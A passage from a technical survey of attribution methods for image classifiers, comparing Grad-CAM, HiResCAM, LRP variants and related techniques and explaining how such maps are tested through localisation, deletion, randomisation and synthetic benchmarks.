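Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks. It replaces the weight with the channel's average gradient and sets negative scores to zero:

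$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad M_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

HiResCAM keeps a separate gradient for each cell:

$$M_{\text{HiResCAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\, A_k(i,j).$$

This is gradient times input at the last feature map, so in a ReLU network it gives the same result as the basic LRP rule stopped at that layer. If the network averages its last feature maps, the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, and all three methods differ at most in scale and in how they treat negative scores.

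Grad-CAM and HiResCAM disagree when later layers treat locations differently. Suppose a channel has the value 4 in both a left cell and a right cell, and the logit equals the left value. The gradients are 1 for the left cell and 0 for the right. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and gives both cells a score of 2, although the right cell has no effect on the logit. HiResCAM gives the left cell 4 and the right cell 0.

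Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, produced this failure in a trained network. They gave VGG-16 a 14 by 14 final feature map and permanently cut the connections from its bottom nine rows to the classifier. The network still placed the right class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet images. Grad-CAM nevertheless gave positive scores to the bottom of the image, which could not affect the output. Several other CAM methods also use one weight per channel for the whole map, but HiResCAM is the exception.

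They also prove that in a small network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image is not black, even over the disconnected half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because with random weights the sum inside Grad-CAM's formula is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which is enough to make the average positive.

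The cut-off rows of cells in the VGG-16 experiment lie over the bottom 144 pixel rows of the image, but only the bottom 54 pixel rows cannot affect the output. The fifth row of cells, the lowest still connected, is centred 72 pixels from the top, and its theoretical receptive field extends another 98 pixels down. The other 90 pixel rows under the cut-off cells can therefore still influence the class score through cells higher up. Even with HiResCAM, knowing which cells affect the score is not enough to know which pixels do.

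Enlarging the grid assumes that a cell's value reflects the pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a crucial assumption of CAM and questions it because cells in deep networks have very large receptive fields. Its example is DeepLab, a network for labelling image regions, whose CAM maps show a checkerboard pattern even when the object is in one place.

Some arithmetic shows how far off the assumption can be. A cell of a 7×7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. If the cell's sensitivity follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 64 pixels, the cell's own square extends a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. About 19.7% of the weight lies in that range horizontally and the same share vertically, so the square holds

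$$0.197^2 \approx 0.039,$$

or about 4% of the weight. Spreading the weight evenly over the image would already put 2% there. A square that holds half of the weight has to be about 135 pixels wide, or more than four cells.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) fitted a Gaussian to the average gradient of VGG-16's last feature map and found standard deviations of 31.8 and 33.4 pixels. The grid is finer here, with cells 16 pixels wide, and a cell's own square again holds about 4% of the Gaussian.

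These shares describe average sensitivity, but the evidence on a particular image can be more concentrated or lie elsewhere. In the five-input network, the first hidden unit is centered on the second input and has the value 5. Enlarging the hidden layer would assign this 5 to the second input, even though that input is zero. The basic rule correctly assigns 4 to the first input and 1 to the third.

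Attribution maps are usually enlarged by interpolating between neighbouring cells. Kim, Koo and colleagues instead spread each cell's score over the image as a Gaussian of the measured width, using the same cell scores as HiResCAM. With a standard deviation of 20 pixels instead of 32, the maps looked much like those of Grad-CAM, which they attribute to the smoothing effect of averaging the gradients. The wider Gaussian represents the uncertainty about location more accurately, but it cannot reduce that uncertainty, because every cell gets the same Gaussian on every image.

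### Silencing one location

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the assumption on individual images. Their method, Feature Activation Map Explanation, changes an image step by step to suppress the activity at one location of the last feature map, and then shows which pixels changed. For a location with channel values $a_c$, the quantity to reduce is $\mathcal{L} = \sum_c |a_c|$, and activity at other locations does not count. Each step moves the image $x$ against the gradient:

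$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{1}{255}\, \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\max |\nabla_x \mathcal{L}|}.$$

The most sensitive pixel value changes by one grey level per step, and the others change by less. After 500 steps, the program takes the absolute difference from the original image, converts it to greyscale, blurs it with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels and scales it to a maximum of 1. Mapping all 49 locations of a 7×7 grid takes 24,500 backward passes.

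For a photograph of a bear, some feature map locations in ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background around it. Zhang and Günther conclude that receptive fields are neither uniform nor local, and that enlarged cell maps can therefore mislead.

They also compared face recognition networks of different depths on a face in profile. In the shallow network, each location depended on a fairly fixed area near its own position. In the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101, the areas were larger and shifted, so locations in the top row depended on the centre of the face.

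Part of this shift may come from the image border. In a 224-pixel image, a top-row cell of a 7×7 map has its centre 16 pixels from the edge. If its receptive field is a symmetric Gaussian with a standard deviation of 64 pixels, the border cuts off 40% of it, and the average position of the rest is 41 pixels below the cell's centre. Wider fields lose more at the border, so deeper networks would show a larger shift even if their filters did not favour the centre of a face.

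The evidence is mostly visual. Zhang and Günther show maps for a few images but do not measure how often the main evidence for a location lies outside its cell. In their tests of the settings, the maps settled after roughly 75 to 200 steps, and steps beyond 300 mainly added activity in the background. The standard setting of 500 steps may therefore exaggerate the width of the fields.

The method also measures sensitivity, although its many small steps can add up to a large change. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 3 when $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, and this value comes entirely from $x_1$. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so the procedure lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ at the same rate until both are 1.5. The map then gives both inputs the same score. Similarly, a blank patch of sky in an image can score highly because a pattern drawn there would inhibit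 the unit.

### Tracing all the channels of a location

Attribution methods such as LRP avoid this problem by dividing a unit's actual value. For a whole location, however, LRP produces a separate score for each channel, and someone has to choose how to combine them. Kim, Han and Kwak give an example with two channels, in which one source location has the scores (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4). Adding the scores ranks the second location higher, by 0.8 to 0. Adding their absolute values ranks the first higher, by 2 to 0.8.

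Sharing Ratio Decomposition, which Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the model*, introduced, treats the channel values at a location as one vector. Let $v_j$ be the vector at location $j$ before the ReLU. A convolution is a sum over the locations under the filter, so

$$v_j = \sum_i \hat v_{i \to j},$$

where $\hat v_{i \to j}$ is the part that comes from location $i$ of the layer below. The sharing ratio measures how much of $v_j$ this part supplies in the direction of $v_j$ itself:

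$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i \to j},\, v_j \rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose four locations contribute (3, 1), (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their sum is (4, 0), which has a squared length of 16. Each location's share is the dot product of its contribution with the sum, divided by 16, so the shares are 12/16, 8/16, −4/16 and 0. The shares always add up to 1. The third is negative because that location's contribution points in the opposite direction to the sum, and the fourth is zero because that location's contribution is at right angles to the sum.

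The receptive fields then follow layer by layer. The field $F$ of a pixel is the pixel itself, and the field of every later location is a weighted sum of the fields below it:

$$F_j = \sum_i \mu_{i \to j}\, F_i.$$

At a skip connection, the vector that bypasses the block adds one more term to the sum. If all the ratios were equal, this recursion would reproduce the path counts behind the effective receptive field, up to a scale factor, so Sharing Ratio Decomposition can be seen as path counting with weights that depend on the image. With a single channel, the ratio is $\hat v_{i \to j}/v_j$, the same share as in the basic LRP rule.

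Using vectors makes the division more stable, since the squared length of a vector with hundreds of channels is rarely close to zero. But it does not remove the choice of how to combine channels. For nonzero channel values, the ratio equals

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \sum_c \frac{v_{j,c}^2}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}\; \frac{\hat v_{i \to j,c}}{v_{j,c}},$$

which is an average of the basic rule's shares, weighted by the squares of the channel values. Channels with large values dominate, whether or not the later layers rely on them.

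The weights also depend on the arbitrary scale of each channel. If two locations contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1), their ratios are 4/5 and 1/5. Doubling the second channel and halving the next layer's weights for that channel leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, but the contributions become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the ratios both become 1/2. The basic LRP rule applied to a class logit gives the same result after such a rescaling.

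Another difference from LRP is that the vectors are taken before the ReLU, so they include channels that the ReLU then silences. To justify this, Han and colleagues ran a network on an image and recorded which units were silent and which unit had the largest value in each max-pooling window. They then gave the network an empty image but imposed the recorded pattern. VGG-16 still classified 57.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 69.8% normally, and ResNet-50 classified 56.9%, compared with 74.4%.

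The experiment shows that the pattern carries much of the information about the class, but it doesn't establish how much credit a pixel should get for keeping a unit inactive. At a location with the values (3, −4), the inactive second channel has 16/25, or 64%, of the weight in the sharing ratios. So the field mostly shows why a feature was absent, even though the next layer receives only the 3.

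For a class map, the method computes a weighted sum of the fields of the last feature map. Each location's weight is its Grad-CAM score for the class, taken before negative values are set to zero, minus the average score over all classes. Only positive weights are kept. In ResNet-50, the class therefore affects only the weights of the 49 fields. In VGG-16, whose classifier treats each location differently, the weights have the same problem with averaged gradients as Grad-CAM.

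### Tracing one channel

Concept Relevance Propagation explains one channel at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start with ordinary LRP and add a mask at a chosen layer. To keep only channel $c$, the backward step from the unit at location $(p,q)$ in channel $k$ to a lower unit $i$ becomes

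$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,k)} = \frac{z_{i,(p,q,k)}}{z_{(p,q,k)}}\; \delta_{kc}\; R_{(p,q,k)},$$

where $z_{i,(p,q,k)}$ is the lower unit's contribution to the upper unit's total $z_{(p,q,k)}$, and $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for the others. Below the masked layer, propagation continues as usual. The maps of all the channels in the layer add up to the ordinary LRP map, and the sum of one map is that channel's contribution to the class.

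Splitting the map this way can change how we interpret it. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map was brightest at the head. The separate maps showed channels for a red spot and black eyes on the head, and others for dotted textures on the body. One of the dotted-texture channels contributed most to the prediction. In a photograph of a dog, fur contributed more to the class than the eye did, but the ordinary map did not show this because the eye's relevance fell on far fewer pixels.

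Propagation can also start inside the network, from a channel's activations or a single unit. The map then shows what activated that channel or unit, whether or not any class depends on it. A feature can be active without being used, and in one ResNet channel the correlation between the units' average activation and their average relevance was only 0.11.

Achtibat and colleagues use such maps to find out what a channel detects. They collect the images that activate it most strongly, crop each one to the theoretical receptive field of the most active unit, and compute that unit's relevance map within the crop. They then smooth the map and black out everything below 40% of its maximum.

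For one channel, the strongest images included a bird with a red spot on its head and a power drill with a blue spark. The relevance maps highlighted the stripes on the bird's breast and thin, hair-like sparks beside the drill. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the more striking red spot and blue spark had misled them too. Another channel responded to a few red and orange pots near the bottom left corner of a picture of a field of flowers.

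Cropping alone works well in early layers, where receptive fields are small. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a full-sized crop is 196 pixels wide and keeps 77% of a 224 × 224 image. At the end of ResNet-50, cropping removes nothing, because even a corner location's receptive field covers the whole image. A crop shows only where the evidence could be, so a viewer who attributes the activation to the most striking object in it is guessing.

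Enlarging the channel's activation map narrows the search without tracing the activation back through the network. Achtibat and colleagues consider this sensible for convolutional networks, since activations tend to keep their position from layer to layer, and object mainly to the blur. Zhang and Günther reject the step for deep networks. The two views are compatible if keeping position is only a tendency. A cell's average sensitivity is usually greatest near the centre of its receptive field, but with a standard deviation of 64 pixels, the weight lies about 80 pixels from the centre on average. An enlarged map is therefore reasonable for finding the general area of the image but poor for identifying the exact feature.

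Concept Relevance Propagation and Sharing Ratio Decomposition can both locate evidence more finely than a cell. The first maps the evidence for a channel, and the second maps the evidence for a location. A channel's map is better for finding out what one filter detected, but it assumes that the channel represents something coherent, which training does not guarantee. A location's map does not depend on this assumption, though it can mix evidence for several unrelated features.

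Concept Relevance Propagation also has the weaknesses of the LRP rules used in the layers below the mask. If those layers use the positive-only rule, two channels active at the same location of a deep layer could get nearly the same map because of the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found. The bird's channels had clearly different maps, but this does not rule out the problem, because they were also active in different parts of the image.

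### When features fire far from their evidence

Convolution favours nearby pixels, but vision transformers lack this constraint. They divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. An attention layer lets every token take in information from every other token, so a single layer can move information across the whole image.

Kim, Han and Kwak studied features in a CLIP-family transformer, which is trained to match images with captions. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each token as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They traced features back to the image with a version of LRP adapted to attention.

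One feature, labelled "Despair", fired most strongly on an irrelevant patch of background, but its instance-specific field was concentrated on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another, labelled "Three", fired at seemingly arbitrary places. Its fields showed three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

The labels are interpretations, but a test supports the fields themselves. Kim, Han and Kwak started from a blank image, restored patches one by one, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It generally returned faster when they first restored the patches with the highest attribution scores than when they first restored the patches where the feature had been most active.

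The transformer also has a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. This token has no position in the image, so enlarging an activation map is impossible for it. It still has an instance-specific field, which for one of the token's features covered green areas throughout the scene.

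## How attribution maps are tested, and the results

A map can look convincing and still be wrong, and for an ordinary classifier and photograph nobody knows the correct map. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by checking whether the highest scores fall on the object, whether replacing high-scoring pixels lowers the output, and whether the map changes when the network's weights do. A fourth kind of test uses networks or data built so that researchers know at least part of the correct answer.

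### Scores on the object

The simplest localisation test, the pointing game, counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. It takes no account of the rest of the map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use all the positive scores instead:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu\,\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the positive relevance inside a box around the object, $R_{\text{tot}}$ is the positive relevance in the whole image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. If the box covers a quarter of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 2.4. For a uniform map, $\mu$ would be 0.25 and $\mu_w$ would be 1. The weighting corrects for large objects, since any map gets a high $\mu$ when the object fills the image.

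Localisation tests assume that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with the dataset's mean colours. On both of their image collections, covering the box lowered the correct class's logit more, and the difference was clearest for small objects. On average, then, the object mattered more than its surroundings, but a network may still rely on the surroundings in a particular image. If it recognises a boat by the water, for example, a correct map highlights the water and fails the test.

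The network may also need only part of the object, or the absence of a feature. Samek and colleagues illustrated this in 2015 with a handwritten 3. A map that covers the strokes evenly locates the digit perfectly but does not show what distinguishes it from an 8, which includes the empty space on the left where an 8 would have strokes. A test based on the digit's own pixels would count relevance in that space as an error.

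### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion tests, also known as pixel flipping, do not assume that the network uses the object. A program replaces pixels or patches in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records the output after each step. With a good ranking, the output falls early. The first version inverted the pixels of black-and-white images, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. Their measure is the average fall in the output over $L$ replacements,

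$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. They then average this over all images. If an output of 10 falls to 6 and then to 3, the measure is (0 + 4 + 7)/3 = 3.67. If it falls to 7 first, the measure is 3.33.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, in the order each method ranked them, which changed 15.7% of each image. On all three of their image collections, LRP's order lowered the output most, followed by deconvolution's and then the gradient's. On one collection of scenes, the gradient's order lowered it less than a random order did. Several of these researchers had also developed LRP, but they point out that the test does not use conservation, so it does not favour LRP by design.

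An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. For both tests, most recent papers report the area under the class probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

The results depend on what replaces the pixels. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on ConvNeXt Small, a modern convolutional network, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and three kinds of replacement. The table compares Grad-CAM with the paper's own method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), in a version that adjusts to each image in three steps.

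| Replacement | Grad-CAM, deletion | AHA, deletion | Grad-CAM, insertion | AHA, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.237 | 0.122 | 0.595 | 0.568 |
| Mean colour | 0.308 | 0.174 | 0.661 | 0.624 |
| Blurred image | 0.279 | 0.177 | 0.624 | 0.632 |

The Grad-CAM maps are the same in all three rows, yet their deletion area is 30% larger when pixels are replaced with the mean colour than with black. The replacement also determines which method scores best on insertion. Deletion scores from papers that used different replacements are therefore not comparable.

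One reason is that replacing pixels adds new edges, as it does in occlusion. For example, blacking out exactly the pixels of a dog leaves a dog-shaped silhouette. ROAD, a variant of the test, fills the gap based on the surrounding pixels and adds some noise, which makes the outline harder to recognise.

AHA's lead on deletion is also less impressive than it looks, because AHA is a separate neural network trained to do well on deletion and insertion. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe these tests as proxies for the quality of an explanation.

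Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, so they cannot show whether the sizes of the scores are right. They also can't determine the right order when two inputs are useful only together. With the product $x_1x_2$, deleting either input first takes the output to zero, so every division of credit between them gets the same result. A good deletion score is evidence that the top-ranked pixels matter as a group, for the replacement values used.

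### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the new maps with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same while the upper layers were being randomised, although the network could no longer classify anything. Positive-only propagation would fail similarly because it converges, which makes a map nearly independent of the upper layers.

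Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test ranks methods differently from tests of faithfulness to the output, and they gave two reasons not to use it for ranking. The first is that an uninformative map can get an excellent score. Random noise does, if it is drawn afresh each time, because each map is uncorrelated with the previous one.

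Their second argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, so strongly active channels will probably still contribute most to the output. If two units have the values 10 and 1, and each feeds the output through a random weight with a mean of zero and the same spread, the first unit's expected squared contribution is 100 times the second's. A correct map would therefore usually favour the first unit both before and after the randomisation, and this similarity would count as a fault in the test.

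Most of these researchers helped to develop LRP, which tends to do badly on the test, but both arguments hold regardless and narrow what the test can show. A map that stays the same when all the weights are random cannot explain what the network learned, but small differences between methods' test results mean little.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show how the results can mislead. They measured the rank correlation between maps from trained and randomised networks on 100 images, where a value near zero counts as a pass. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, averaged −0.08 over three convolutional networks, but the individual values were 0.24 for ResNet50, 0.00 for ConvNeXt and −0.49 for VGG16. For VGG16, the randomised network's map partly reverses the original order, so the two maps are clearly related.

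Randomisation can still reveal a weakness that deletion tests miss. The basic version of AHA computes a map from only the image and the class name. The classifier affects AHA only during training, so randomising the classifier afterwards would not change the map.

Schinagl and colleagues retrained a vision transformer on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and the transformer learned to rely on the circle. An AHA network trained on the original transformer still highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. It highlighted the circle only after further adjustment steps using the retrained transformer.

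### Image grids with disconnected cells

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested attribution maps on grids of photographs. Each cell contains an image of a different class, which the network classifies confidently when the image is shown alone. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell of the chosen class. A uniform map scores 1/9 on a 3×3 grid.

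The grid makes the localisation test harder, because a map that highlights every object no longer passes. But the test still assumes that only the zebra's cell affects the logit for "zebra". In an ordinary network, receptive fields extend across several cells, so the elephant in another cell can also affect that logit, and some attribution outside the zebra's cell may be correct.

To remove this doubt, Rao and colleagues changed the network. In the strictest version, the convolutional layers process each cell separately, and each class output receives input from only one cell. The other cells cannot affect that output, so any attribution to them is an error.

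The gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero, so the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients pass. LRP passes under every rule because relevance travels only along connections. Grad-CAM fails because of its averaged gradients, as it later did in the VGG-16 network with disconnected rows, while HiResCAM would pass.

Passing the disconnected test is a minimum requirement. The test checks that a method assigns no attribution to regions that cannot influence the output, but not how it distributes attribution within the connected cell. The plain gradient gets a perfect score on this test even when its map is mostly noise.

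Rao and colleagues also found that comparisons are often unfair because people compute Grad-CAM at the last feature map and other methods at the pixels. Some of the other methods located the right cell much better when they were also computed at a late layer, especially after smoothing. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation tests therefore comes from the layer where it is computed rather than from its formula.

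### Questions about rendered scenes

*CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), uses computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what colour the small metal cube is. The program that drew the scene records which pixels belong to each object, so the researchers know where in the image the answer is.

The benchmark uses two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of positive relevance that falls on the relevant objects. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top-scoring pixels that lie on those objects, counting only as many top pixels as the objects contain. If the cube covers 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 highest scores fall on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. A single extreme score can dominate mass accuracy but hardly changes rank accuracy.

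These scenes offer few of the shortcuts found in photographs, where a network can recognise a boat from the water around it. Colours and positions are random, so a network that answers most questions correctly must be using the right object. Different questions about the same image also make different objects relevant, so a map that highlights every object does badly.

LRP did best of the three methods tested on an early version of the benchmark, which had about 40,000 questions. Integrated gradients came second and gradient times input third. Two of the benchmark's three creators had also worked on LRP.

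Which objects should receive relevance is still partly an assumption, because we know from the scene what information the answer requires, but not each step of the network's calculation. To find the small metal cube, a network may have to check that the other objects are not small metal cubes, so relevance on those objects could be correct. For questions that involve several objects, the benchmark therefore offers alternative sets of relevant objects, from narrow to broad.

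### Planted DNA motifs

DNA sequences allow a more exact test because a program can check relevance letter by letter. A network usually receives a sequence as four channels, one each for A, C, G and T. At each position, the channel for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0. Many of the important patterns are motifs, short sequences that particular proteins recognise.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* includes a simulation from October 2026 in which the data and the network are artificial. The program creates 32 random eight-letter motifs and inserts each into about 30% of the 512-letter sequences. The network has one filter per motif, with a weight of 1 for the correct letter at each position and a bias of −7. The filter outputs 8 − 7 = 1 for a complete match and 0 when seven or fewer letters match.

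In one variation, each filter ignores one of its eight positions. The weights there are zero and the bias is −6, so the filter responds whenever the other seven letters match. The correct map has a gap at the ignored position. The table shows the results of applying several propagation rules to such a filter when its input contains a complete motif and its relevance is 1.

| | Each of the seven letters used | Ignored letter |
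|---|---|---|
| Fall in output if the letter changes | 1 | 0 |
| Basic rule, bias included | 1 | 0 |
| Basic rule, bias left out | 1/7 | 0 |
| Positive-only rule | 1/7 | 0 |
| Flat rule | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The flat rule fills the gap because it ignores the weights. The other rules leave it empty, and the basic rule with the bias included also gives the exact effect of changing each letter. These values follow from the formulas. The paper shows recovered motifs only for filters that use all eight positions, and those motifs are clear in its maps, which use the basic rule.

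The simulation also shows that a correct map of a filter can mislead someone looking for what matters in biology. The program generates outcomes that depend on some of the motifs. In the variation with the ignored position, it also inserts altered motifs that differ only at that position and have no effect on the outcomes. In the harder of two settings, the filter responds in 25% of the sequences that lack a real motif. A correct map of such a response highlights the seven matching letters, although they have no effect on the outcome.

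Whole filters can mislead in the same way. The network's outputs use 16 filters, but only eight of their motifs affect the outcomes. The other eight filters are shortcuts, included to imitate a network that has learned to rely on irrelevant patterns, and their maps are just as clean. In one run with exact filters, the eight filters with the most relevance included five shortcuts. A statistical test picked the right eight by checking whether each filter's relevance carried information about the outcomes beyond that of the other filters.

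This network provides an exact answer but is less realistic, because it has only one convolutional layer followed by a weighted sum. Problems that build up over many layers, such as convergence, cannot appear in it. The paper also applies its procedure to a trained network with five convolutional layers, which predicts DNA activity in zebrafish cells. Several selected filters matched known motifs of proteins active in the corresponding cell types. This result is encouraging, but the test is weaker because nobody knows exactly which letters that network uses.

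### Rankings that change with the test

Kim, Han and Kwak compared 13 established methods on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 photographs with outlined objects. The table gives scores for the pointing game, for the share of positive attribution inside the object, and for fidelity, the researchers' measure of faithfulness to the network. Higher is better for all three. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD) is the researchers' own method, shown here in its coarsest version.

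| Method | VGG16: pointing | Share inside | Fidelity | ResNet50: pointing | Share inside | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.793 | 0.394 | 0.093 | 0.654 | 0.370 | 0.063 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.845 | 0.363 | −0.005 | 0.888 | 0.396 | −0.002 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.892 | 0.480 | 0.022 | 0.871 | 0.498 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.869 | 0.416 | −0.017 | 0.759 | 0.382 | −0.016 |
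| Positive-only LRP | 0.855 | 0.456 | 0.098 | 0.543 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.946 | 0.424 | 0.128 |
| SRD, 7×7 | 0.945 | 0.424 | 0.179 | 0.946 | 0.544 | 0.130 |

Positive-only LRP's pointing score falls from 0.855 on VGG16 to 0.543 on ResNet50, while Grad-CAM's stays at about 0.95. For LRP, the drop amounts to about 235 more misses on 752 images. Kim, Han and Kwak link the weaker results of many methods on ResNet50 to its skip connections, but did not test this explanation for LRP.

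Noise that affects any method computed at the pixels may explain part of the fall. The plain gradient's score also fell, by 0.14, while the score of SmoothGrad, which averages out noise, did not. But LRP's score fell more than twice as much as the gradient's, so LRP probably has a further problem.

The treatment of skip connections and batch normalisation is a likely cause. ResNet50 has both, the original VGG16 has neither, and programs differ in how they pass relevance through them. Some of ResNet50's skip connections use only one location in four, which can concentrate relevance in isolated pixels. One such pixel on the background is enough to cause a miss in the pointing game. Isolated pixels can't be the whole explanation, because the share of relevance inside the object also fell.

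Convergence alone is a less convincing explanation. It makes maps for different classes alike, but in a photograph with one main object, those maps could still highlight the object. Repeating the test with different treatments of the skip connections and normalisation would help to separate these causes.

The result applies to a single rule used throughout the network, not to the combinations of rules that most people now use. The comparison also comes from researchers with a rival method. SRD gets the same pointing scores as Grad-CAM at the same resolution, probably because it takes its class weights from Grad-CAM. Its clear advantage at this resolution is on ResNet50, where a larger share of its attribution falls inside the object.

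The best method differs between columns of the table. On VGG16, LRP puts more of its score inside the object than Grad-CAM does, but its highest-scoring pixel falls outside the object more often. Guided backpropagation locates objects well in both networks because it partly reconstructs the image, but its fidelity is low and it fails the randomisation test.

The results also depend on the dataset. In another experiment, Kim, Han and Kwak measured fidelity for a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. LRP scored 0.039 and Grad-CAM 0.005, the reverse of their order on ImageNet-S50.

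Møller and colleagues found similar reversals between networks. They scored maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. Insertion started from a blurred image, and deletion replaced pixels with zeros. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that preserve the class score. Ra-NEM, their own method, is a network trained on the same kind of test.

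| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 |

Of the nine methods in the full comparison, RISE came first on VGG16, second on ResNet50 and seventh on ConvNeXt. Møller and colleagues suggest that its smooth masks suit the older networks better than ConvNeXt, which begins by dividing the image into small patches. Ra-NEM came first on two of the networks but only fifth on VGG16, even though it was trained to do well on the test.

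Their other results make the explanation for RISE less certain. When they used the same replacement for insertion and deletion on ConvNeXt, RISE scored higher than integrated gradients, whether the replacement was noise, zeros or blurring. With zeros, RISE scored 0.267 and integrated gradients 0.191. RISE also did better when they measured how much of the image they had to replace to change ConvNeXt's prediction, with 44% for RISE and 53% for integrated gradients. Unless these runs differed in some other way, RISE ranks below integrated gradients on ConvNeXt only because the main test combines two different replacements.

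## How much of a prediction comes from context

If a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, a correct map has to put some relevance on the water. Localisation tests count this as an error. But if the map is roughly right, the relevance outside the object estimates how much the network relies on context. Experiments that replace the background can check this estimate, and their results do not always agree with it.

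### The outside-inside relevance ratio

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, introduced a ratio that compares the mean relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box with the mean inside it:

$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{p\ \text{outside}} R_p}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{p\ \text{inside}} R_p},$$

where $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of pixels outside and inside the box. At a ratio of 1, the average background pixel has as much relevance as the average pixel in the box.

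A low ratio can hide a large total, because there are usually more pixels outside the box than inside. If the box covers a fraction $b$ of the image, the share of all relevance that lies outside is

$$s = \frac{\rho\,(1-b)}{b + \rho\,(1-b)}.$$

If a box covers 20% of the image and the average relevance per pixel outside it is 0.25 times the average inside, the outside and inside totals are proportional to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so half of all relevance lies outside. At the same ratio, the outside share is 83% for a box that covers 5% of the image and 14% for one that covers 60%.

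The box is also a crude outline. A bar 100 pixels long and 10 wide fills its box when it lies flat, but only 17% of its box when it is tilted by 45 degrees. Bach and colleagues give the example of aeroplanes photographed during take-off. The sky in the corners of the box counts as part of the object, which makes the ratio too low. A box drawn too loosely has the same effect, while one that cuts off part of the object makes the ratio too high. In the published version of *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues found higher ratios on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, an older photograph collection, and suspected that many ImageNet boxes cover too little of the object.

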